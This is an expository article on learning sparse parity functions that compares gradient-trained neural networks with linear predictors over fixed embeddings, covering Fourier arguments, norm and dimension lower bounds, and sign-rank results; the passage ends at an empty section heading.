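# Learning sparse parities with gradient descent: neural networks compared with linear predictors over fixed features

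## The sparse parity problem and the two kinds of learner

A parity function takes a string of bits and returns one of two values, depending on whether a particular subset of the bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. In the sparse parity problem, a learner receives random strings with their parities, knows that only a few bits matter, and must find which ones. Cryptographers rely on a noisy version of the problem being hard. In neural network theory, the problem is used to compare two kinds of learner. A small network trained by gradient descent can find the hidden bits, while a method that fixes its features in advance and learns only how to weight them has provable limits. Parities have therefore become a standard example of the difference, as *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) notes in its survey of the field.

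### Parities, and a case small enough to do by hand

Write each bit as a sign, +1 or −1, so that an input is a string x = (x_1, …, x_n). For a set S of positions, the parity function is

χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S.

The parity function on S equals −1 exactly when an odd number of the bits in S are −1. If −1 stands for a binary 1 and +1 for a binary 0, multiplying the bits is the same as taking their XOR. When S has k members, the function is called a k-parity. The bits in S are the relevant bits, and the other n − k are irrelevant.

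Take n = 5 and S = {1, 3}, so the label is x_1·x_3. Flipping bit 1 or bit 3 alone always flips the label, and flipping bits 2, 4 or 5 never does. A learner who knows that k = 2 starts with ten candidate pairs, and each labelled string rules some of them out:

| String | Label | Pairs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1) | −1 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,5}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {4,5} |
| (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1) | +1 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {4,5} |
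| (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1) | +1 | {1,3} |

Three examples are enough here, but the learner had to list every pair and cross pairs off, and that list becomes enormous as n and k grow. Under uniform inputs, the learner cannot avoid the list by starting from a rough guess and improving it one bit at a time.

### Why a nearly correct guess looks like a random one

Under the uniform distribution on the Boolean cube, all 2^n strings are equally likely. The correlation of two functions f and g is the average of f(x)·g(x) over these strings, written E[f·g]. If f and g take values ±1, their correlation is 1 minus twice the fraction of strings on which they disagree, so a correlation of 0 means they agree on exactly half the strings.

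In the product of two parities χ_S and χ_T, any bit that lies in both sets appears squared. Each bit is 1 or −1, so its square is 1, and the product reduces to the bits that lie in exactly one of the sets. If S and T differ, there is at least one such bit. These bits are independent and each averages 0, so their product also averages 0. The parities are therefore orthonormal, meaning that each has correlation 1 with itself and 0 with every other. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls this the crucial fact underlying the whole subject.

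In the example, the guess {1, 2} has one position right. Its product with the true parity is x_2·x_3, which is +1 on half the strings, so the guess is correct half the time. The guess {4, 5} has no position right and is also correct half the time. With k = 10, a guess with nine of the ten positions right is still correct exactly 50% of the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the accuracy of a guess therefore gives no information about which of its positions are correct until all of them are. This argument requires uniform inputs. If, for example, the relevant bits tend to agree with one another, single bits can correlate with the label, and some of the positive results about networks depend on this correlation.

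Orthogonality also limits how much any other function can have in common with the parities. Let f be any function of the string with values between −1 and 1. Its correlation with χ_S, written f̂(S) = E[f·χ_S], is its Fourier coefficient on S. Take any collection of parities, subtract from f the part they account for, and square what is left. The average of a square cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ E[(f − Σ f̂(S)·χ_S)²] = E[f²] − 2·Σ f̂(S)² + Σ f̂(S)² = E[f²] − Σ f̂(S)².

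The first equality holds because products of different parities average to 0 and each χ_S² is 1. Since f² is never more than 1,

Σ f̂(S)² ≤ 1.

This is Bessel's inequality. If the collection contains all 2^n parities, the sum equals E[f²], which is Parseval's theorem. For example, the majority vote of three bits has coefficient 1/2 on each single bit and −1/2 on the product of all three. The squares of these four coefficients add up to 1, so majority has no correlation with any other parity.

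The inequality limits the total squared correlation between one bounded function and all the parities. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible parities, so the average squared correlation is at most 1/19,600, and a typical correlation is no larger than 1/140. A feature chosen without knowing S can therefore match a few parities well but not most of them. The limits on fixed embeddings build on this fact.

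### What is easy and what is hard

Identifying S takes few examples. Two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so each random example eliminates any given wrong candidate with probability 1/2. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k positions out of n, so after m examples, fewer than C(n,k)/2^m wrong candidates remain on average. With n = 50 and k = 3, this bound is about 0.001 after 24 examples. In general, about k log n examples are enough to determine S.

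How hard it is to find S depends on noise. Without noise, S can be found by solving linear equations. Each position i has an unknown s_i, equal to 1 if i is in S and 0 if not. Each labelled string gives one equation modulo 2: the s_i at the positions holding −1 must add up to 1 if the label is −1 and to 0 if it is +1. The first string in the table gives s_2 + s_3 + s_5 = 1. Slightly more than n random strings are usually enough to determine all n unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel unknowns, solves the system in roughly n³ steps whatever k is.

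Elimination cannot use the fact that S is small, because a limit on the size of S is not a linear equation. The three strings in the table give three equations in five unknowns, with four solutions: {2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. Only {1, 3} has two members, but elimination cannot single it out. A learner with only k log n examples therefore has to search. According to *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015), the best known running time in that case is about n^(k/2), from a method credited to Dan Spielman. The method lists how every set of k/2 positions would label the examples, then looks for two entries whose product reproduces the true labels. Because it enumerates halves of S instead of all of S, its running time is roughly the square root of that of plain enumeration. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find S from so few examples is a long-standing open question.

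Elimination fails when each label is flipped with probability η, because it adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. If 5% of labels are wrong, the sum of 50 equations is right only 50.3% of the time. Enumeration still works, since the true parity agrees with a share 1 − η of the labels and every wrong one with about half, but it requires trying all C(n,k) candidates. Barak and colleagues report the common belief that even very little noise forces any algorithm to take about n^(ck) steps for some constant c, a conjecture they trace to Alekhnovich (2003). *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) confirms that no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

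Researchers have managed to shrink the constant. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) combines sparsity with algebra when the noise is low. Its method picks about k/η positions at random, which include all of S with probability about (k/(ηn))^k. Elimination on those positions needs about k/η examples, and the chance that none of their labels is flipped is about e^(−k). Repeating until the positions include S and the labels are all correct takes on the order of (ηn/k)^k tries, up to a factor of another constant raised to the power k. If the noise rate falls like 1/√n, the exponent of n is halved, but it still grows in proportion to k.

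Two related problems have confusingly similar names. In learning parity with noise, or LPN, the hidden set can have any size. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) and needs about as many examples. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) still lists that time as the record. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, describe the hardness of LPN as a foundational assumption in cryptography. In "sparse LPN", the example strings have few 1s, as *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) explains, but the hidden set need not be small.

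Most of the results comparing networks with fixed features concern clean labels, where Gaussian elimination would beat both. The problem is still attractive because one can calculate exactly what information each kind of learner can use, and because gradient descent, which averages over many examples, cannot easily exploit the algebra that Gaussian elimination relies on.

### The two learners

The simpler learner is a linear predictor over a fixed embedding Ψ, which turns each string into N numbers called features. The designer has to choose Ψ before seeing any labels. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = ⟨w, Ψ(x)⟩, and training adjusts only the weight vector w. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) assumes that every feature lies between −1 and 1 and that w has Euclidean length at most B. The predictor therefore has two measures of size,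 the embedding dimension N and the weight norm B. The norm matters as well as the dimension because a large enough weight can amplify a faint trace of the right parity in some feature.

The designer can tailor the embedding to the problem, for example by making every k-parity a feature. A linear predictor then solves the problem with a weight of 1 on the correct feature and 0 on the rest. For n = 50 and k = 3, this embedding has 19,600 features, which a computer can handle easily, but for k = 10 it has more than ten billion.

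The perceptron, an early learning machine, was a predictor of this type that took the sign of a weighted sum of fixed features. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron computing the parity of all n bits must have at least one feature that depends on every bit. A short proof uses correlation. If a feature does not depend on some bit, flipping that bit reverses the parity but leaves the feature unchanged, so the feature's correlation with the parity is 0. Any weighted sum of such features therefore also has correlation 0, but a sum whose sign matched the parity on every string would have positive correlation. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, name the book's treatment of parity and similar problems as a main cause of the scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s.

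The other learner is a one-hidden-layer network,

f(x) = Σ u_j·σ(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j), summed over j = 1, …, r.

Each of the r units takes its own weighted sum of the input bits, adds a constant b_j and applies a nonlinear function σ, most often the ReLU, max(0, z). The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and r is its width. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The ideal direction comes from the population gradient, which is an average over the whole input distribution. In practice, training uses a batch of examples to estimate this gradient.

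Freezing every w_j and b_j at its random starting value and training only the u_j makes the network a linear predictor over r fixed features. In a fully trained network, the w_j can also change in response to the labels. A linear predictor's loss is a convex function of its weights under either of the usual training losses, so it has no bad local minima, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the best value available. If that learner fails, the cause is its features. A network's loss is not convex, so even when good parameters exist, a proof is still needed that training reaches them.

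Both learners output a real number f(x), and its sign is the predicted label. For a true label y, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) and the squared loss is (y − f(x))². The 0–1 error is the share of inputs on which the sign is wrong. The baseline for both losses is 1, the value for a predictor that always outputs 0.

The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so the average hinge loss is never below the 0–1 error, but it can be much higher. For example, the predictor f(x) = 0.01·χ_S(x) labels every example correctly but has a hinge loss of 0.99. Multiplying its weights by 100 would reduce the loss to 0, but the larger weights may exceed a bound on the weight norm. So a theorem that some class of predictors cannot get its hinge loss much below 1 does not, by itself, show that those predictors misclassify anything. Some of the best-known bounds on fixed embeddings are theorems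 of this type.

When the output is 0, the gradient of the hinge loss with respect to any parameter is minus the correlation between the label and the output's derivative with respect to that parameter. The gradient of the squared loss is twice that. The label is a parity, so under uniform inputs Bessel's inequality limits how large these gradients can be for most choices of S.

### The tangent kernel and the theory before 2020

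A network can also behave like a linear predictor while all of its parameters are training. Collect the parameters into one vector θ with starting value θ_0. As long as θ stays close to θ_0, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ⟨∇f(x; θ_0), θ − θ_0⟩,

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is linear in θ − θ_0. Apart from the starting output, which many analyses set to 0, it is a linear predictor whose features are the derivatives at initialization. Those features depend on the random starting weights but not on any label, so they form a fixed embedding, with one feature per parameter. A network with n = 50 inputs and r = 1,000 units has 52,000 of them. The inner product of two inputs' feature vectors is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, and the name also serves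 for the learning method that uses it.

The approximation is good when the network is very wide and its output is suitably scaled. Small changes to many parameters then add up to a large change in the output, while the curvature that the Taylor expansion leaves out stays small. Training therefore acts like convex optimization, and one can prove that it succeeds.

This was an advance, because general guarantees for training non-convex models are hard to obtain. But it also meant that the theorems covered only functions that a linear method could have learned. In 2020, Daniely and Malach listed some two dozen papers proving that gradient-based training learns some class of functions in polynomial time. To their knowledge, all of them except a result about learning a single neuron concerned functions that a linear classifier over a fixed embedding can also represent, and most of the proofs linearized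 the network near its initial weights. They found this disappointing, since networks do far better than linear methods in practice.

A few earlier results had shown neural networks outperforming random features, which are embeddings drawn at random from a distribution fixed in advance. According to Daniely and Malach, some concerned regression and did not carry over to classification, while others proved only a polynomial gap, so a linear method could still learn the same functions in polynomial time, though less efficiently. They used sparse parities to prove an exponential gap for classification that holds against every fixed embedding, random or not, but they had to use non-uniform inputs to prove that the network learns the parities.

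## How much weight norm a fixed embedding needs

Daniely and Malach proved a limit on fixed embeddings. The limit follows from the orthogonality of parities and a few lines of algebra, which give a stronger result than their published theorem.

### Daniely and Malach's theorem

Take any embedding Ψ whose N features all lie between −1 and 1, and consider every predictor ⟨w, Ψ(x)⟩ whose weight vector has length at most B. Theorem 1 of Daniely and Malach says that if k ≤ n/16, there is a set S of k bits for which all of these predictors have

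average hinge loss ≥ 1/2 − √N·B / (2^k·√2).

The loss can get down to 1/4 for every S only if √N·B is at least about 0.35·2^k, so either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with k.

The bound starts from 1/2, rather than from the hinge loss of 1 for a predictor that always outputs 0, because the input distribution is uniform only half the time. In the other half, the relevant bits all have the same sign. Daniely and Malach take k to be odd, so the label equals that sign and any single relevant bit predicts it. They use 0 as the lower bound on the loss for these easy inputs. For the uniform inputs, they show that the loss is at least 1 − √(2N)·B/2^k for some S, and averaging this with 0 gives the theorem. The 1/2 therefore does not mean that fixed embeddings can reach a loss of 1/2 on uniform inputs.

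### A direct proof for uniform inputs

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, gave a shorter argument that works for many convex losses. For the hinge loss it starts from the fact that max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) is never less than 1 − y·f(x). Put y = χ_S(x) and f(x) = ⟨w, Ψ(x)⟩, and average over uniform inputs:

average hinge loss ≥ 1 − ⟨w, c_S⟩, where c_S = E[χ_S(x)·Ψ(x)].

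Each entry of the vector c_S is one feature's Fourier coefficient on S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨w, c_S⟩ is at most ‖w‖·‖c_S‖. The predictor's edge, the amount by which its loss on the target χ_S falls below 1, is therefore at most B·‖c_S‖.

It remains to show that c_S is short for most S. Bessel's inequality says that the squared Fourier coefficients of a single feature Ψ_i, added up over all sets S of size k, come to at most E[Ψ_i²]. Adding these inequalities over all the features gives

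Σ_S ‖c_S‖² ≤ E[‖Ψ(x)‖²] ≤ R²,

where R is the largest length of Ψ(x) over all inputs. There are C(n,k) sets, so the average of ‖c_S‖² is at most R²/C(n,k). An average of numbers never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares, so the average of ‖c_S‖ is at most R/√C(n,k). Therefore

average over S of the best hinge loss ≥ 1 − B·R/√C(n,k).

At least one S must be as bad as the average, so this is also a bound for the worst target.

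At w = 0, the gradient of the average hinge loss is −c_S. The loss is convex in w, so it never falls below its tangent plane at 0, and a small gradient there limits how much the loss can decrease anywhere within distance B. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so a small initial gradient places no such limit on how far training can eventually reduce it.

The same reasoning covers any convex loss that has a fixed value ℓ₀ and slope −y when the prediction is 0. The tangent is then ℓ₀ − y·f(x), and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Half the squared loss and twice the logistic loss both satisfy this condition.

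Daniely and Malach gave a longer proof. They added a penalty (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, showed that the minimizer of the penalized loss lies close to 0, and converted that distance into a difference in loss using the fact that the loss changes by at most √N per unit of distance. This last step weakens the bound. When k ≤ n/16, C(n,k) ≥ (n/k)^k ≥ 16^k, so the direct proof has at least 4^k in the denominator where theirs has 2^k. They need k ≤ n/16 only to replace C(n,k) with a power of 16, and the direct proof doesn't need it.

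For n = 144, k = 9 and a million features, Theorem 1's lower bound on the loss falls to 0, and so gives no information, once B reaches 0.36. The direct bound, applied to the uniform half of the same inputs, stays positive until B reaches about 7,500.

### An embedding that meets the bound

The direct bound is tight for the embedding that has every k-parity as a feature, so it can't be improved in general. Each of the C(n,k) features is 1 or −1, so every Ψ(x) has length √C(n,k), and the bound reduces to 1 − B. Putting weight B on the correct parity and 0 on the others gives the output B·χ_S(x), whose hinge loss is 1 − B for B ≤ 1 and reaches 0 at B = 1.

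This embedding has a small weight norm but long feature vectors. Dividing every feature by √C(n,k) would give the feature vectors length 1 and increase the correct weight to √C(n,k), without changing any prediction. The bound depends only on the product B·R, so B is meaningful only once the scale of the features is fixed. Under Daniely and Malach's convention, Ψ(x) has length at most √N, and the embedding dimension enters the bound only through this limit.

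For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.73 × 10^13 possible parities, and the square root of that is about 4.16 million. With a million features between −1 and 1, R is at most 1,000, so the average loss is at least 1 − B/4,160. An average hinge loss of 0.1 therefore requires B of at least about 3,700. The table gives the smallest B that the bound allows for other targets and numbers of features.

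| Features (N) | Average loss 0.99 | Average loss 0.5 | Average loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 420 | 21,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 million | 42 | 2,100 | 3,700 |
| 100 million | 4.2 | 210 | 370 |

Weights with these norms are easy to store, since a vector of a million weights has norm 3,700 if a typical weight is about 3.7. The values are only minimum requirements. A particular embedding with a million features might need a much larger norm, or might not reach a loss of 0.1 with any weights. A large norm matters mainly because choosing the weights reliably then takes more examples.

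The bound is weak for small problems. With n = 50 and k = 3, it allows an average loss of 0.1 once B·R reaches about 126. The exponential gap appears only when k grows with n.

### Kernels with infinitely many features

The bound depends on N only through R, so it also applies to embeddings with infinitely many features. Such embeddings are common in practice because many learning algorithms need only the kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨Ψ(x), Ψ(x′)⟩, which can be easy to compute even when Ψ(x) has infinitely many entries. The squared length of Ψ(x) is K(x, x), so R² is the largest value of K(x, x). *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) defines the norm requirement of a class of targets for feature vectors of length at most 1 in a space of any dimension.

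The Gaussian kernel is a good test case because one can calculate its performance exactly. It has infinitely many features, and K(x, x) = 1 for every x. On strings of signs it takes the form q^d, where d is the number of positions at which x and x′ differ and q is a number between 0 and 1 set by the kernel's width. The squared length of c_S is the average of χ_S(x)·χ_S(x′)·K(x, x′) over two independent uniform strings. Each position contributes its own factor to this average. An irrelevant position contributes (1 + q)/2, because the strings agree there half the time. A relevant position contributes (1 − q)/2, because a disagreement there also reverses the sign of the product. Hence

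‖c_S‖² = ((1 + q)/2)^(n−k) · ((1 − q)/2)^k.

If w has length B and points in the direction of c_S, the predictor's output is B·‖c_S‖·χ_S(x). The best loss for this kernel is therefore 1 − B·‖c_S‖ until it reaches 0.

The formula is largest when q = 1 − 2k/n, which is 0.8 for n = 100 and k = 10. With this q, a hinge loss of 0.1 requires a weight norm of about 10 million. The general bound for feature vectors of length 1 is about 3.7 million, so replacing a well-tuned Gaussian kernel with any other kernel can reduce the required norm by at most a factor of three on average over the targets.

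### The embedding comes first

The theorem concerns an embedding Ψ that is fixed before S is chosen. Training chooses w afterwards, so the weights can depend on the target but the features cannot. No single parity is hard for every embedding, because for any particular S, the embedding with χ_S as its only feature gives zero loss with a weight of 1.

The proof also shows that failure is typical. If a fixed embedding achieves an edge of at least δ on a target, then ‖c_S‖ ≥ δ/B for that target. The squares of these lengths, summed over all targets, add up to at most R², so the embedding can achieve that edge on at most (B·R/δ)² targets. With a million features between −1 and 1, a weight norm of 10 and an edge of 0.1, the limit is 10 billion parities, which is fewer than one in 1,700 of all the parities with n = 100 and k = 10.

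Choosing the features at random does not avoid the bound. Kamath and colleagues study random embeddings because several popular methods use them, including the tangent kernel of a randomly initialized network. The bound on the average over S holds for every draw of the features, so it also holds for the average over draws. So for at least one S, the best loss, averaged over the random choice of features, is at least 1 − B·R/√C(n,k). A designer could avoid this only by making the random choice depend on S.

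If the inputs are uniform, the designer can look at any number of unlabelled strings before choosing Ψ without learning anything about S. In Daniely and Malach's distribution, however, two relevant bits agree three-quarters of the time, while any other pair agrees half the time, so a designer who saw enough unlabelled strings could find the relevant bits by counting agreements and then use χ_S as a feature. Daniely and Malach's theorem therefore covers only embeddings that the designer fixes before seeing any inputs or labels.

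### Margins and the number of examples

Earlier work on kernels expressed the same limit in terms of margins. If the features are scaled so that every Ψ(x) has length at most 1, and β is a weight vector of length at most 1, the hinge loss relative to a margin γ is max(0, 1 − y·⟨β, Ψ(x)⟩/γ). This loss penalizes an example unless its prediction has the right sign and a size of at least γ. Substituting w = β/γ gives the ordinary hinge loss with weight norm at most B = 1/γ, so allowing a smaller margin is equivalent to allowing a larger weight norm.

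*Improved Guarantees for Learning via Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Srebro, 2008) proves that for any M pairwise uncorrelated target functions, such as parities, no kernel achieves an average hinge loss of 0.5 or less on every target at a margin of 8/√M. A loss of 0.5 on every target therefore requires a weight norm B greater than √M/8. The direct proof raises this requirement to √M/2.

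Their proof instead assumes that some kernel does well on every target and derives a contradiction. A random hyperplane through the origin of the feature space defines a function h, where h(x) is 1 or −1 according to the side on which Ψ(x) falls. Balcan and colleagues show that, under that assumption, the correlation between h and each target has an expected size of more than γ/8. But h takes only the values ±1, so by Bessel's inequality the average size of its correlations with the M targets is at most 1/√M. These bounds contradict each other when γ = 8/√M. Earlier results had comparable margin bounds, but only for predictors with much lower error. This theorem rules out even a loss halfway between that of perfect prediction and that of always outputting 0.

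The standard guarantee for support vector machines, which minimize the hinge loss while keeping the weights small, requires a number of examples proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the margin. For uncorrelated targets, this number is at least of order M. With n = 100, k = 10 and a loss of 0.5, B² is more than 4 × 10^12, whereas a learner that can search all the candidates can usually determine S from about 54 random examples.

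A guarantee may require more examples than the algorithm needs. Kamath and colleagues therefore define one quantity for the number of examples a kernel method needs and another for the number after which a norm-based guarantee applies. They prove upper and lower bounds showing that the second quantity grows as the square of the required norm, up to a dependence on the accuracy parameter. To bound the first, they need a different argument, based on dimension.

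The limit is also specific to the Euclidean length of the weights. With all k-parities as features, the correct predictor has one nonzero weight, equal to 1, so the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. An algorithm that limits this sum instead of the Euclidean length needs roughly k log n examples, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Kamath and colleagues point out that this method can learn any finite class of functions, but that it is not much different from searching the class directly. The algorithm has to handle all 1.73 × 10^13 features explicitly, because the kernel shortcut works only with Euclidean lengths.

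The targets do not have to be exactly uncorrelated. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that if M targets have pairwise correlations all smaller than 1/M, the edge is at most B·√N/M^(1/12), up to a constant. The small exponent comes from the method of proof. The matrix of pairwise correlations has 1s on the diagonal, and the absolute values of the other entries in each row sum to less than 1, so no eigenvalue exceeds 2. Bessel's inequality then holds with an extra factor of 2, and the direct proof gives an edge of at most B·R·√(2/M).

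*The Polynomial Method is Universal for Distribution-Free Correlational SQ Learning* (2020) extends the argument to other classes of Boolean functions, allowing the input distribution to vary along with the target. In this setting, the best general-purpose embedding is close to the obvious one, whose features are all products of up to d input bits. The d required is the approximate degree of the class, which is the lowest degree at which polynomials can approximate its functions.

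### Why the bound does not apply to classification error

Everything above concerns the hinge loss. Barak and colleagues derive a similar result, Theorem 5 of their paper, from work by Kamath and colleagues and by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz. In the notation used here, their result is that if every Ψ(x) has length at most 1 and N·B² < ε²·C(n,k), then for some S every predictor within the norm limit has a loss greater than 1 − ε. They use it to argue that the small networks in their experiments cannot be acting as tangent kernels.

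The theorem is correct for the hinge loss, but its condition is stricter than necessary. When the feature vectors have length at most 1, the edge is at most B/√C(n,k), so B² < ε²·C(n,k) is enough. The factor N applies under the other convention, in which each feature separately lies between −1 and 1.

However, Barak and colleagues state the theorem for "the 0-1 loss or hinge loss", and it is false for 0–1 loss. In one counterexample, the features are all the k-parities, each divided by √C(n,k) so that every feature vector has length 1. The weight is ε/2 on the correct parity and 0 on the rest. Then N·B² is ε²·C(n,k)/4, so the theorem's condition holds, but the output always has the same sign as the label. The 0–1 error is therefore 0, whereas under the theorem it would be more than 1 − ε.

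Changing the constants would not repair this version. Shrinking the weights never changes the sign of a prediction, so a limit on their norm excludes no classifier. Kamath and colleagues leave the 0–1 loss out of their definition of the norm requirement for the same reason. Any lower bound on classification error has to come from the number of features.

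## How many dimensions a fixed embedding needs

The norm bound gives no limit if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Any limit must then come from the number of features, N, and its strength depends on how success is measured. For squared loss, a fixed embedding still needs about as many features as there are parities. If the sign must be correct on every input, the proven lower bound drops to the square root of that number. If a small share of the signs may be wrong, very little is proven, and a strong lower bound would settle an old question about circuits.

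### Squared loss

The functions ⟨w, Ψ(x)⟩, for all possible w, form a linear space V of dimension at most N. Under squared loss, the best prediction of χ_S is the function in V closest to it, which is its orthogonal projection onto V. To measure the projection, choose functions e_1, …, e_d that span V and are orthonormal in the same sense as the parities, with d ≤ N. Since χ_S has length 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives

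smallest E[(χ_S − f)²] over f in V = 1 − Σ_j E[e_j·χ_S]².

Each term in the sum is a squared Fourier coefficient of e_j. By Bessel's inequality, the squared coefficients of a single e_j, added over all sets S of size k, come to at most E[e_j²] = 1. Adding over j gives at most d, so

average over S of the best squared loss ≥ 1 − N/C(n,k).

This argument does not depend on the size of the weights. Kamath and colleagues prove a more general theorem that also covers random embeddings, and apply it to the class of all 2^n parities. They find that, with the squared loss scaled as it is here, a loss of at most ε on every parity requires at least (1 − ε)·2^n features.

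The bound is tight. If the features are N of the k-parities, the loss is 0 on those targets and 1 on all the others, so the average is exactly 1 − N/C(n,k). Some choices of V give every target this same loss, so considering the worst target instead of the average would not improve the bound.

A network with n = 30 inputs and width 10 has 320 parameters, since each unit has 30 input weights, a bias and an output weight. Its tangent kernel has one feature for each parameter, and Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, add one more for the network's initial output. For k = 4 there are 27,405 possible parities, so the average squared loss over them is at least 1 − 321/27,405, or about 0.988, compared with 1 for always outputting 0. This bound holds for every random initialization and however long the linearized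 model trains, although networks of this size can learn such parities with ordinary gradient descent. For the tangent kernel to reach an average loss of 0.5, the network would need at least 429 units.

The projection argument extends to correlated targets. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the M × M matrix of correlations between M targets of length 1. Any N-dimensional space leaves a total squared error of at least λ(M − N), so the average loss over the targets is at least λ(1 − N/M). Parities are uncorrelated, so for them λ = 1.

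Kamath and colleagues used this more general bound to strengthen a 2019 result by Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir about single ReLU units with Gaussian inputs and weights of polynomial size. Yehudai and Shamir proved that random features cannot approximate every such unit unless either the number of features or the size of the learned coefficients is exponential in n. They conjectured that the number of features must be exponential whatever the coefficients, and Kamath and colleagues confirmed this.

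### Correct signs on every input

A classifier's output needs only the correct sign, which can take fewer features. Two bits have four parities, counting the constant function 1 as the parity of the empty set, and three features are enough to classify all four correctly. Let the feature vectors of the inputs (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The table gives suitable weights for each target and the resulting outputs.

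| Target | Weights | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x_1 | (1, 1, −3) | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| x_2 | (1, −3, 1) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| x_1·x_2 | (3, −1, −1) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every output has the correct sign. With three features, the average squared loss over four parities is at least 1/4, and these outputs, after halving, have a loss of exactly 1/4 on each parity. The loss is nonzero only because some outputs are three times as large in magnitude as others.

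The saving grows with n. We can split 30 bits into 15 pairs and form each new feature by multiplying together one of the three features from each pair. This gives 3^15 features, about 14 million. Because the sign of a product is the product of the signs, these features are enough to classify all 2^30 parities (more than a billion) correctly.

Jürgen Forster proved in 2002 that such savings have a limit. The sign-rank of a matrix of signs is the smallest dimension in which one can assign a vector to every row and every column so that each inner product has the sign of the corresponding entry. For a matrix A with R rows and L columns, Forster's theorem is

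sign-rank of A ≥ √(R·L) / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. Let the rows be the k-parities, the columns the 2^n inputs, and the entries χ_S(x). The column vectors are then the feature vectors Ψ(x), and the row vectors are the weights. The rows of A are orthogonal and each has length 2^(n/2), so ‖A‖ = 2^(n/2). Therefore

N ≥ √(C(n,k)·2^n) / 2^(n/2) = √C(n,k).

The proof turns a statement about dimension into one about norms. Multiplying any Ψ(x) by a positive number does not change the sign of a prediction. Neither does applying an invertible linear map to all the feature vectors, as long as the weights change to compensate. Forster showed that, after a tiny adjustment of the vectors if necessary, these two operations can give every Ψ(x) length 1 and also spread the vectors evenly, so that

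E[⟨w, Ψ(x)⟩²] = 1/N for every w of length 1.

Now let w_S be a weight vector of length 1 that gives the right sign for χ_S on every input. Its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so their absolute values are at least their squares, and the average absolute value is at least 1/N. Because the signs are all correct, this average equals the correlation between the output and χ_S, which is at most ‖c_S‖, where c_S is the vector of the features' Fourier coefficients on S. With feature vectors of length 1, the average of ‖c_S‖ over S is at most 1/√C(n,k). Hence 1/N ≤ 1/√C(n,k), so N ≥ √C(n,k).

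| Bits and parity size | Number of parities | Features for average squared loss 0.5 | Features for correct signs everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, k = 3 | 19,600 | at least 9,800 | at least 140 |
| n = 30, k = 4 | 27,405 | at least 13,703 | at least 166 |
| n = 100, k = 10 | 1.73 × 10^13 | at least 8.7 × 10^12 | at least 4.16 million |

The figures in the last column may be far below the true requirement. For all parities of 30 bits, Forster's theorem gives a lower bound of 32,768 features, while the construction with pairs uses 14 million.

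### A small share of wrong signs

Learning rarely requires a predictor to be right on every input, and Forster's bound is fragile in this respect. In the proof, the outputs lie between −1 and 1, so wrong signs on a share ε of the inputs can reduce the correlation by up to 2ε. The same steps then give

average over S of the best 0–1 error ≥ ½·(1/N − 1/√C(n,k)).

With n = 100, k = 10 and 1,000 features, the average error is at least 0.05%. This bound does not rule out an error of 1%, and it is trivial beyond 4.16 million features.

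Kamath and colleagues prove a lower bound that tolerates large errors but grows only linearly. They show that a fixed embedding needs a number of features at least proportional to n to approximate the n functions that each return one input bit, for any fixed error below 1/2 on every target. The bound carries over to k-parities. Of these, n − k + 1 use the first k − 1 positions and one other. Multiplying these targets and all the features by the product of the first k − 1 bits turns each target into a single bit, so the number of features needed is at least proportional to n − k + 1.

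A class of functions can need many features for perfect classification but far fewer for approximate classification. Kamath and colleagues give a class of 2^n functions for which an embedding needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) features, for some constant c, to get every sign right. But a random embedding with on the order of n⁴/ε features has an expected error of at most ε on every function in the class, under any input distribution. Its features and weights take extremely large values, so a norm bound would exclude it. It is unknown whether the parities behave like this class.

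### Why a better bound would settle a question about circuits

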